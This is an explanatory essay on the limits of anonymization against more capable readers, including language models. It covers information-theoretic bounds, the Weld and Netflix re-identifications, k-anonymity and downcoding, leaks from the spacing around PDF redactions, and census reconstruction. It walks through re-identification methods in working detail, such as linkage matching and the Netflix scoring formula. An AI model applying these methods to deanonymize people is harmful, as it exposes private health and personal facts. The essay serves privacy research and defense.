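# Can a weaker model reliably hide what a stronger model will be able to infer?

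## The problem: a guardian, a release and a more capable reader

Organizations and individuals often share information after taking out the parts they want to keep private. A statistical agency publishes tables about a town but withholds the individual census forms. A hospital removes names from patient notes before giving them to researchers, and a company edits interview transcripts before posting them. Before each release, someone has to judge what a stranger could work out from what is left.

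*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) points out that inferring private facts from text once required hiring people, whereas language models can now do it cheaply and in bulk. Such a model may also draw on more knowledge than the people who prepared the release, reason better than they do, and search the web. Can the weaker party still predict what the stronger one will infer?

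The *guardian* is whoever or whatever decides what to remove or change before a release, such as an agency, an editor, a masking tool or a small language model. The *reader* is whoever or whatever tries to infer the protected facts from the release. The *capability gap* is the difference between what the two can infer from the same material. A guardian that is more capable overall can still face this gap if the reader knows a fact needed for the inference and the guardian doesn't.

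A *direct identifier*, such as a full name, an email address or an identity number, identifies a person by itself. An *indirect identifier*, or quasi-identifier, does so only in combination with other details. Examples include a postcode, a birth date or a description of an unusual project at work. *Redaction*, which means deleting or masking parts of a text, works fairly well on direct identifiers because most of them have a recognizable form, which a description of a project lacks. European data protection law covers both kinds of identifier, but Staab and colleagues observe that the standard commercial tools mostly search for names, numbers and addresses.

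*Auxiliary information* is what the reader knows or can look up besides the release. A reader can use it in two harmful ways. *Re-identification* attaches a name to a record or text that no longer has one. *Attribute inference* works out a fact about a person, such as age or home town, that the text never states, and it can succeed even if the person stays nameless. *Utility* is the share of a text's or table's usefulness that survives the protection. Deleting all of a text would protect everyone in it but leave no utility, and *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) cites recent work on how overly aggressive editing makes a text unusable well before that point.

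### An example in bits

Staab and colleagues discuss an online comment that begins "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". Suppose the guardian has to hide the commenter's year of birth. It deletes the second sentence, because the commenter's current age and the date of the post give the birth year to within one year. The first sentence remains. A guardian that doesn't know when the iPhone came out can't infer a birth year from it, because a person of any generation could have been nine at an undated event.

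Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, with $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ equally likely possibilities. If the people who post such comments have birth years spread evenly over about 60 years, the uncertainty before reading is $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits. For this guardian, it is still 5.9 bits after reading. A reader that knows the iPhone went on sale on 29 June 2007 can work out that anyone aged nine that day was born between 30 June 1997 and 29 June 1998. The two possible birth years are almost equally likely, so about 1 bit of uncertainty remains. This reader has gained 4.9 of the 5.9 bits from a sentence that the guardian passed as harmless. If another post by the same author mentions a birthday in October, the birth year must be 1997 and the uncertainty falls to zero.

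A common measure of an anonymizer is the share of sensitive passages it removes, and by that measure the guardian scores about one half. Staab and colleagues argue that it should score zero, since a reader can still infer the age. They treat privacy as a worst-case measure, so an anonymizer gets no credit for the clues it removes if a single one remains.

The guardian could easily have fixed this. "I was a child when the first iphone was released" would leave about nine possible birth years, or roughly 3 bits of uncertainty, if a child is someone between five and twelve, and it would barely change the story. But the guardian had no reason to make that edit because it could not detect the problem.

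### Information that depends on who is reading

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) generalized this asymmetry in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Classical information theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. By that measure, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, though that information is of little use to anyone who can't decrypt it.

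So Xu and colleagues fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that a given observer is able to use, a *predictive family*. Each rule $f$ takes a text $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible value $y$ of the hidden fact. (The family must also allow the observer to ignore the text, a technical condition that stops information from going negative on average.) Two quantities follow, the uncertainty that the family's best rule leaves without the text and the uncertainty it leaves with it:

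$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

The *predictive V-information* from the text to the fact is the first quantity minus the second. It measures, in bits, how much the text reduces this observer's uncertainty about the fact.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$ it measures what this observer can use.

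These are averages over many texts. For a single text, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) compares the probability that the best rule gives to the true answer with and without the input. In the telephone example, the guardian gives the true birth year a probability of 1/60 either way, so the difference in log probability is 0 bits. The reader goes from 1/60 to 1/2, a difference of $\log_2(1/2) - \log_2(1/60) \approx 4.9$ bits. The reader's prediction rule includes the year 2007, which the reader already knows and the text never mentions, so the framework handles a lack of knowledge as easily as a lack of computing power.

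Now suppose the reader can use every rule the guardian can, and some others. Call the reader's larger family $\mathcal{U}$, so that $\mathcal{V} \subseteq \mathcal{U}$. The best rule in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, and therefore

$$H_{\mathcal{U}}(Y \mid X) \le H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Because of this inequality, testing the text on itself gives the guardian only an upper bound on the reader's remaining uncertainty, when it needs a lower bound. If both parties start from the same base rates, as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, the text is at least as informative for the larger family. The guardian's measurement is then a lower bound on the leak, and the actual leak can exceed it by any amount. In the telephone example, the lower bound was zero.

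Shannon's mutual information is an upper bound on what any family of readers can infer, but it will rarely help the guardian. It allows the reader unlimited computation, so it is likely to be high for any text with substance, and Xu and colleagues describe it as notoriously hard to estimate for complex data. V-information for a restricted family is easy to estimate from samples, with error bounds. The guardian can therefore measure quite precisely what readers in its own family can infer, but it can hardly measure what a more capable reader could, which is what it needs to know.

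With real models, the guardian and the reader each have rules the other lacks, and the reader can recover hidden information without being the stronger model. Xu and colleagues tested this on three datasets common in fairness research. They turned personal records into numerical features meant to hide a sensitive attribute such as gender or age, trained the features to defeat one family of attackers, and then attacked them with another. The features usually leaked least to the attacker they were trained to defeat. In one pairing, the features were trained against an attacker that compares each record with known examples, and a plain two-layer neural network recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

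Six years later, researchers who erase attributes from a model's internal representations are still working on the same difficulty. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear attackers, and proposes one that withstood them in its tests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) considers a custodian who releases medical data as internal representations and wants to hide, for example, that a patient has had a chest tube. The erasers it studies are guaranteed only against linear attackers, and only on the data used to fit them, so the study has to test what nonlinear attackers can still recover.

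### Why encryption does not solve it

Weak parties routinely hide things from strong ones. A cheap phone can encrypt a message so that an intelligence agency cannot read it. In the terms above, the ciphertext has high Shannon information about the message but almost no V-information for anyone without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence. Without the seed, no algorithm can distinguish the output from pure chance in a realistic amount of computing time. The phone doesn't have to predict how the agency will reason, because its encryption relies on the conjecture that no efficient reader can recover the message without the key.

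A guardian can't borrow this approach, because encryption relies on a key that the intended recipient has and the eavesdropper lacks. A redacted text must stay useful to the same reader it hides information from. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork makes a similar point about statistical databases in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, where she says that the attacker "is also a user". In her example, someone asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether X has the trait. Encrypting the stored records wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the correct answers to two legitimate questions.

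In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed an encryption-like guarantee for statistical databases, under which nobody could learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard in general. In their example, a person's exact height is secret, and a database publishes average heights by nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and learn Gross's height, even though the remark and the table each reveal little on their own.

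The proof shows how to turn the useful content of a release into a decryption key. It extracts a string of random-looking bits from whatever the release teaches its readers that they did not already know, then combines those bits with a secret about some person so that the result looks like noise. The reader is given this noise as auxiliary information. Anyone who has it and then reads the release can recompute the bits, remove them and recover the secret. Only a release that teaches nothing is immune, hence the paper's summary that "the obstacle is usefulness itself".

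Dwork and Naor concede that this adversary is arguably contrived, and they do not conclude that we should give up on limiting disclosure. The theorem shows that harmful auxiliary information always exists, but how often a real reader has it is an empirical question. Some auxiliary information is easy to find, such as the launch date of the iPhone, which is in any encyclopedia.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

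*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) also pairs a weak model with stronger ones, but it studies nearly the opposite question of whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. To simulate this, the researchers trained strong models on labels from a much weaker one, and the strong models outperformed it. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 reaches with correct labels, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident predictions. Results were poor on reward modeling, the task of predicting which answers people prefer.

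Later work has recovered more of the gap. In 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that human researchers recovered 23% of it after seven days of work on a pair of small models, and that a team of Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results did not carry over to production. *Trust Functions* (2026) gets further by learning which of the weak teacher's labels to trust and training on those.

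The usual explanation is that the strong model already knows the task and the weak labels only draw that knowledge out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds this assumption into its mathematics. A supervisor therefore benefits when the stronger model fills in what the weaker one missed, but for a guardian this is the leak. A reader that supplies the missing 2007 does exactly what Burns and colleagues hoped a student would do, so good results in their field are not reassuring here and may even be a bad sign. A supervisor can also tolerate a few percent of wrong labels, whereas a guardian that misses one clue in a hundred has exposed whoever that clue belonged to.

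### Predicting the reader, or limiting every reader

A guardian can protect a release by predicting what the reader will infer and editing until the prediction looks safe. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) writes the task down as an optimization. Starting from an original text $x^{(0)}$, find the edited text $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \; U(x^{(0)}, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{asr}(x) \le \delta$$

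where $U$ is utility, $\delta$ is the highest acceptable risk, and $P_{asr}$ is the rate at which a *specified attacker* infers the private attributes. Put a better attacker into $P_{asr}$ and a text that met the limit may break it, without one word having changed. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) accordingly describes this as a weaker but more operational notion of privacy. It includes everything from an editor's hunch to adversarial anonymization, in which one model guesses and another edits until the guesses fail. Staab and colleagues, who developed that method, say openly that it guarantees nothing against a more capable adversary or one with more background knowledge.

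The alternative is to limit what any reader, however capable, can infer. The guardian can withhold the data altogether or, for published statistics, use differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published output. The guardian then doesn't need to predict what the reader can do, but has to accept less accurate results or leave some things unpublished.

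Some schemes fall in between. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) uses a framework that assumes the reader starts with at least $b$ bits of uncertainty about the whole dataset, and caps the Shannon information that the output carries about any single record. Shannon information is defined without limits on the reader's computation, so the cap holds however well the reader reasons. But it may fail if the reader starts with less than $b$ bits of uncertainty. To choose $b$, the guardian has to estimate what the reader already knows, and that kind of estimate was wrong in the telephone case.

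A guardian hides a fact reliably if it can state, before the release, a limit on how well readers will infer the fact, and that limit then holds for every reader that gets the material, including those the guardian could not test. Withstanding the known attacks is not enough. The limit must also hold for each person the release describes, because the average can be excellent even when a few people are fully exposed. And the release must remain useful enough to be worth having.

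The limit should count only what the release adds to the reader's prior guess. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a model correctly guessed a writer's sex from a comment about lipstick shades after every explicit mention of it was gone. They found it unclear whether to call the attribute anonymized. V-information can at least measure the leak. If the topic alone raises the reader's confidence in the right answer from 50% to 90%, the text has leaked about 0.85 bits.

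The standard gets harder to meet over time, because nobody can recall a published text and its readers will include models that do not exist yet. The longer a secret stays sensitive, the more of these models it has to be hidden from. A salary might be sensitive for two years, but a hereditary diagnosis has to stay hidden from every model built while the patient or the patient's children are alive.

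## Hospital records, film ratings and blacked-out documents: what removing names left behind

### The governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which held insurance data on state employees, gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 patients. It had deleted names and addresses, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that this protected the patients. Each record still contained the patient's five-digit ZIP code, full date of birth and sex.

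Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes the roll as two diskettes with the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The hospital data also included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so she could carry out a *linkage attack*, which restores names to a release by matching it against another data source. According to the legal scholar Paul Ohm's account, quoted in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012), six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent his diagnoses and prescriptions to the governor's office.

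The commission did not anticipate the other database. None of the three columns names anyone, so a data holder that looks only at its own file has no reason to worry about them.

Sweeney explained the match by comparing the number of possible combinations with the number of voters. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates give 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters, so many voters have a combination that no one else shares. She estimated from 1990 census figures that ZIP code, birth date and sex probably single out 87% of Americans. The estimate fell to 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% when she used county.

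Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, arrived at lower figures, 61% for the same census and 63% for the census of 2000. He could not explain the gap for certain, but he suspected the 1990 tables, which give ages by ZIP code only in five-year steps. His method is easy to reproduce. Suppose $n$ people of the same sex and birth year live in one ZIP code, and birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The chance that a particular one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is

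$$\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}$$

For 174 people this is 62%, and for a thousand it is 6%. Coarser dates single out far fewer people. Golle estimates that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth single out 63% of Americans, but that the share falls to 0.2% if a release gives only the year of birth.

### Was Weld a special case?

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, argues that Sweeney's match proved much less than people assume. The voter roll covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could have had Weld's birth date and ZIP code without Sweeney knowing. The 2000 census counted 174 fifty-year-old men in that ZIP code. Golle's formula gives a 62% chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday, or 66% if there were only 150 men. Barth-Jones treats the remaining third or so as the chance that the match was wrong. That seems too high, because a second man with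 the same birthday could have caused an error only if his record had been in the hospital data.

In his account, the news coverage made the match certain. Weld collapsed in public on 18 May 1996. Television stations showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported which hospital treated him, what tests he had, and his discharge the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the hospital data could have found his record from those details without the voter roll. An attacker who picks an ordinary resident usually doesn't know whether that person has been in hospital.

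This is a good argument against taking Weld as typical. It is less reassuring for the guardian, because two outside sources could expose the record and the commission had planned for neither. The newspaper reports matched the record on admission date and diagnosis, which are also harder to delete from data meant for medical research. Sweeney, quoted in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, says that any unique combination found in both a de-identified and an identified dataset can re-identify someone, even if it isn't demographic.

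A later test by Sweeney produced few false matches. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 volunteers in a DNA research project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, and the project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames.

The Weld case also changed the law. Since 2003 the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health-data law, has offered hospitals a standard called Safe Harbor, which lists 18 kinds of detail to remove or make less precise. Hospitals that use it reduce birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to three digits at most. Barth-Jones calculates that under this standard Weld would have shared his combination of details with about 7,300 other people.

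### Hiding each person in a group

Safe Harbor fixes the list of details in advance. In 1998 Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati proposed a condition that a guardian can check on the table itself. A table is *k-anonymous* if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least $k-1$ other records. The guardian gets there by coarsening values or deleting them. This invented table is 3-anonymous for ZIP code, birth year and sex:

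| ZIP code | Birth year | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0213* | 1940–49 | M | influenza |
| 0213* | 1940–49 | M | asthma |
| 0213* | 1940–49 | M | hypertension |
| 0214* | 1960–69 | F | breast cancer |
| 0214* | 1960–69 | F | breast cancer |
| 0214* | 1960–69 | F | breast cancer |

Suppose a woman born in 1964 lives in ZIP code 02141, and her neighbor knows she was a patient. The neighbor can't tell which of the last three rows is hers, but all three give the same diagnosis, so attribute inference succeeds even though re-identification fails. The group of men is better protected, but someone who knows that a man in it has neither asthma nor high blood pressure can still infer that he had influenza. Later refinements such as *ℓ-diversity* require some variety among the sensitive values in each group.

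A cautious guardian might treat every column as a quasi-identifier, including the diagnosis. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) shows that even this can leak information. In one example, a table records whether each of four people is old and whether they are rich. One is old and rich, one is old and not rich, and two are neither. To make the table 2-anonymous, the guardian's software blanks out the second column for the two old people. A reader who knows that the software never blanks out more than it has to can infer that one of them is rich and the other isn't, because otherwise their rows would already have matched. The reader can then recover the original table, except for the order of its rows.

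Cohen calls this *downcoding*, and proves that every method in this family is vulnerable to it if the method coarsens values only as far as necessary along a fixed hierarchy (city, then country, then continent). The proof uses specially constructed data, and Cohen knows of no free anonymization package that guarantees minimal coarsening, so it is unclear how much real data the attack would recover. Cohen argues that even a contrived counterexample reveals an unstated assumption about the data. The guardian in the example fully met the definition, and the leak came from the reader's knowledge of the procedure.

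### Film ratings

A guardian who uses k-anonymity normally decides beforehand which columns an outsider might know, but for some data there is no sensible way to do that. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, replacing their identities but leaving the films, the ratings from one to five stars and the dates. An outsider might know about any film in a subscriber's record, because the subscriber could have mentioned it to a colleague.

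Netflix had considered whether the ratings it released could be linked to individual customers. Its website told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and the dates, "you probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because Netflix had released only a sample and had altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested that claim in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*.

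Their attacker starts with a few films that the target has seen, plus a rough idea of the ratings and dates. Some of this may be wrong. The attacker then gives every record in the dataset a score for how well it fits:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\rho_i-\rho_i'|/1.5} + e^{-|d_i-d_i'|/30}\right)$$

The sum runs over the known films that also appear in the record. For film $i$, $\rho_i$ and $d_i$ are the rating and the date (counted in days) that the attacker believes, $\rho_i'$ and $d_i'$ are those in the record, and $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated the film. (The paper prints the exponents without the minus signs and absolute values, but the score only makes sense with them.)

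The bracket measures agreement. A film whose rating and date both match exactly scores 2. If the attacker has the rating wrong by one star and the date wrong by two weeks, the film still scores about 1.14, so an error weakens the evidence without ruling the record out. A rule requiring exact agreement on every film would discard the right record at the first mistake.

The factor in front gives more weight to rarely rated films because they reveal more about who the target is. A film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target rated one particular film. If 100,000 subscribers rated it, the attacker has gained about 2.3 of the 18.9 bits needed to pick one subscriber out of 480,189. If only 100 did, the attacker has gained 12.2 bits. In the dataset, 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most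 popular.

Finally, the attacker accepts the top record if its score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match. This step deals with Netflix's point about the sample, which covered about an eighth of its subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the algorithm on targets in the dataset, then deleted those targets' records and ran it again. With high probability, it found the record the first time and reported no match the second time.

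The attacker could single out 99% of records with eight ratings, even if two were quite wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. To check the alterations Netflix mentioned, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the published records of two acquaintances with their actual histories, and found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

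They also tried the attack with public reviews from the Internet Movie Database, where people often write under their own names. The site's terms limited the test to a few dozen users. Two users each matched a Netflix record, with top scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be chance. One of the matched Netflix records contained strong opinions, which the user had not posted publicly, on political and religious films.

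Netflix misjudged how unique each subscriber's combination of ratings was. Thousands of people may have rated a popular film, so each rating looks harmless to a guardian who considers it alone. But for most subscribers in the dataset, nobody else's list of films was even half the same by the paper's measure. Changing the data enough to create matches that close would have damaged the patterns that contestants needed for their predictions.

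### How common is successful re-identification?

Both cases became standard evidence that anonymization fails. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found fourteen published attacks, which re-identified an average of 26% of records, or 34% in health data. But many of the attacks were small, so the true averages could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 48% overall and from 0 to 74% for health data. Only two of the fourteen targeted data de-identified to an existing standard. El Emam and colleagues consider both the Massachusetts and the Netflix releases badly protected.

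One of those two was a test that the US health department commissioned. Barth-Jones describes how a team bought an expensive commercial database and tried to match it to about 15,000 hospital records prepared under Safe Harbor. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records.

This is the defenders' best evidence, and it supports them on one important point, that coarse dates and ZIP codes make it very hard to do the kind of match Sweeney did. It doesn't measure what an intruder could do with a newspaper report of someone's illness, which, by Barth-Jones's own account, is how Weld was exposed. Safe Harbor's rule on dates wouldn't have protected the Netflix data either. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that an attacker with no dates could still single out 84% of subscribers from eight ratings, six of them correct, if the films were outside the top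 500.

El Emam and colleagues wrote that the evidence was insufficient to judge how well de-identification works, and recommended that data holders keep using the best current methods along with contracts that forbid re-identification. They warned that hospitals that lose confidence in de-identification may share less data for research, or share it with names attached. A later notice, *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015), added a missing disclosure that El Emam had founded a de-identification company.

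A report defended de-identification, and Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that there was no evidence that it works "either in theory or in practice". Princeton CITP's summary of their reply, also titled *No silver bullet*, adds that attempts to quantify how well de-identification works are unscientific. El Emam and Arbuckle responded in *De-Identification* that nobody had called it a silver bullet.

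Cohen's paper reported a successful attack on a release that experts had prepared under a privacy law, something the review had found almost no examples of. EdX, the online course platform of Harvard and MIT, had published records of 476,532 students. Specialists in privacy and statistics oversaw the work with guidance from lawyers, and they chose $k=5$ to comply with the law on student records. They applied it separately to 17 overlapping sets of columns. One set listed the courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the other 16 combined gender, birth year and country with enrollment and forum posts in a single course. When Cohen combined all the sets, 33,925 students were unique. Some only looked unique because others had left their gender or age blank. After allowing for every value a blank might stand for, 9,125 were still unique.

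Students often list the courses they have completed on LinkedIn. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of recruiter access and searched for 135 students whose certificates, with at most one other detail, made them unique in the EdX data. Cohen matched three of them to LinkedIn profiles with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%, but could not confirm the matches because an ethics board had ruled out contacting the students. Anyone who linked these profiles to the EdX data could also learn that each student had dropped out of at least one course.

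Three in 135 is a modest yield for a manual search, and it fits the defenders' view that re-identification is slow and uncertain. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The average rate matters a great deal to a ministry weighing the benefits of sharing hospital data against the harm, but much less to a guardian who has to protect every person in the file. The rate can also rise after the release because techniques improve and other datasets appear, as Narayanan, Huey and Felten point out in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (2015). Published interviews have since shown what language models can add to re-identification.

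One way around the dispute is to control who can read the data and what other data they can bring in. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) notes that the literature describes no additional methods for cases where only approved researchers have access and nobody can bring in other data to match. For released data, *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) derives risk factors from attacks published up to November 2024. Such a checklist should catch another dataset that can be matched to records as the voter roll was, but it can't include a channel that nobody has exploited yet.

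### The spacing around a deleted name

Such a channel turned up in PDF files. When an agency blacks out a name in a report, the letters on either side usually stay where they were, so the gap shows how wide the name was. In 12-point Times New Roman, an "m" is almost three times as wide as an "i", and "Smith" is about 0.7 millimeters wider than "Jones", though both have five letters. A reader with a list of possible names can cross off every one that doesn't fit the gap.

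Researchers already knew that the width of a blacked-out name could help identify it. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) found a finer signal in PDFs made with Microsoft Word. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from those of the font in the PDF. As it exports a line, Word adds up the differences from left to right and shifts a letter whenever the total gets too large. The positions of the letters after a name therefore depend on the name. Deleting the name from the finished PDF usually leaves those letters where they were, with shifts too small to see.

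In simulated redactions of American surnames, the uncertainty before looking at the page was 13.1 bits, allowing for some names being more common than others. The worst case was 10-point Calibri exported from an older version of Word, where the spacing revealed 12.2 of those bits and the most common name that fitted was correct 81% of the time. With a typewriter-style font, where all letters are equally wide, the spacing revealed only 2.7 bits.

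Bland and colleagues tried 11 popular redaction tools. Two only drew a black box over the text, so anyone could still copy it. The others removed the text but kept at least its approximate width, and several also kept the tiny shifts. Turning the page into an image helped, but in a small test at ordinary scanning resolution, the width alone still carried about 8 bits of information.

They then searched public archives. In American court files they found 710 documents that still contained the redacted text, including 6,541 names. In government reports and records they found 778 redactions where the text was gone but the spacing still carried information about it. Very few of these revealed a name outright. Of the 769 in documents released under freedom-of-information law and in inspectors' reports, only three matched exactly one entry in a list of about seven million. More than half matched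 none, usually because the name took a form the list didn't contain. The others typically matched hundreds of entries.

But the number of candidates depends on what else the reader knows. In the smallest archive, most of the hidden words were countries or nationalities, and five of nine redactions had exactly one match. Someone who knows that the missing name belongs to a member of Congress starts with a few hundred possibilities instead of seven million. In this study a person chose the list of candidates for each redaction, and Bland and colleagues note that machine learning could do this instead.

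The people protecting the information were often careful. When the Australian Cyber Security Centre examined redaction in Adobe Acrobat, it checked the software's encryption and the document's metadata and revision history, among other things. It concluded that nothing leaked, but it hadn't checked the positions of the letters.

The US National Security Agency's redaction guide doesn't mention letter positions either, but its advice prevents the leak. Its advice is to replace the sensitive text in the original Word file before making the PDF. If staff use a fixed word such as "REDACTED", Word lays out the page without the name, so no reader can recover the name from the spacing, even through a software quirk that nobody has found. The surrounding sentences may still reveal the name.

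## The 2010 United States census: rebuilding records from published tables

The Massachusetts commission and Netflix both released a separate record for each person. Statistical agencies mostly publish totals instead, assuming that a count of people reveals less than a list of them. The United States Census Bureau made that assumption in 2010. It was about as competent at protecting data as an agency can be. It had disclosure specialists and decades of practice, and the law forbids it to publish anything that identifies a person's answers.

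The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), all working as Census Bureau employees or contractors, report that the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, or nearly 500 per person. Most of the tables described single census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's maps. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, ranging from one person to more than a thousand.

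Before making any tables, the Bureau exchanged a small fraction of households with nearby ones that shared key characteristics. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) calls this technique, known as *swapping*, the most important of the traditional protections. A reader who finds one Vietnamese family in a block's tables can't be sure that the family lives there. The Bureau aimed the swaps at households that stood out. In blocks with fewer than ten people, about a quarter of the swapped records no longer matched the original answers, compared with less than 4% nationwide.

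The Bureau also used coarse categories. Most block tables gave adults' ages in bands such as 25 to 29, and single years of age appeared mainly in tables for tracts, larger areas that typically have a few thousand residents.

The Bureau considered the swapped records too revealing to publish as they stood. When it released individual records for research, it issued only a 10% sample, altered some of the values, and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables made from the same swapped records for every block, with no further protection. This was safe only if nobody could reconstruct the records from the tables.

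### A block worked by hand

*Reconstruction* means recovering individual records from published totals. In an invented example, a block has five residents. The agency publishes the size, median age and mean age of each group, but withholds the figures for any group of fewer than three people.

| Group | Residents | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Women and girls | 3 | 31 | 36 |
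| Men and boys | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Renters | 3 | 31 | 24 |
| Owners | withheld | withheld | withheld |

Write $w_1 \le w_2 \le w_3$ for the ages of the women and girls and $m_1 \le m_2$ for those of the men and boys. Multiplying each mean by the number of people gives

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 108, \qquad w_2 = 31, \qquad m_1 + m_2 = 200 - 108 = 92$$

The reader has already recovered a withheld figure, the combined age of the two males. The ages of the youngest and oldest females add up to 77. The youngest can't be over 31, so the oldest is at least 46, and none of the three females is 34. But the median age of all five people on the block is 34, so one of the males must be 34, and their combined age makes the other 58.

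The renters' ages add up to 72 and the middle one is 31, which leaves 41 for the other two. Only the man of 34 and a girl of 7 can make 41, so the oldest woman is 70. The renters are therefore a man of 34, a woman of 31 and a girl of 7, and the owners are a man of 58 and a woman of 70. Nine published numbers were enough to recover every record, even though the agency followed its rule about small groups, because the rule applies to each row separately and the reader combined the rows.

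Without the row for renters, the girl could be any age from 0 to 31, so 32 sets of records would fit the table. All 32 include a woman of 31 and men of 34 and 58, so the reader would still be certain about three of the five residents. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) develops an attack for this situation, where the statistics don't determine the whole dataset. The attack generates claims about the hidden records, then checks which ones must be true given the published figures.

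### Too many accurate answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved a general result about this in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*. Their database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of $n$ people. A reader can name any group $q$ and ask how many of its members have a 1. The guardian answers with an error of at most $E$.

Suppose first that the reader asks about every possible group, and then finds some list of bits $c$ that fits all the answers to within $E$. The true list $d$ also fits them to within $E$. On any group, therefore, the totals of the two lists are at most $2E$ apart:

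$$\left|\sum_{i \in q} c_i - \sum_{i \in q} d_i\right| \le 2E$$

Let $q$ be the set of people for whom $c$ has a 1 and the truth is 0. Each of them adds one to the difference, so there can be at most $2E$ of them. The same argument limits the wrong zeros to $2E$, so the reader's list is wrong about at most $4E$ people. With a million people and errors of up to 1,000, the reader gets at least 99.6% of the bits right.

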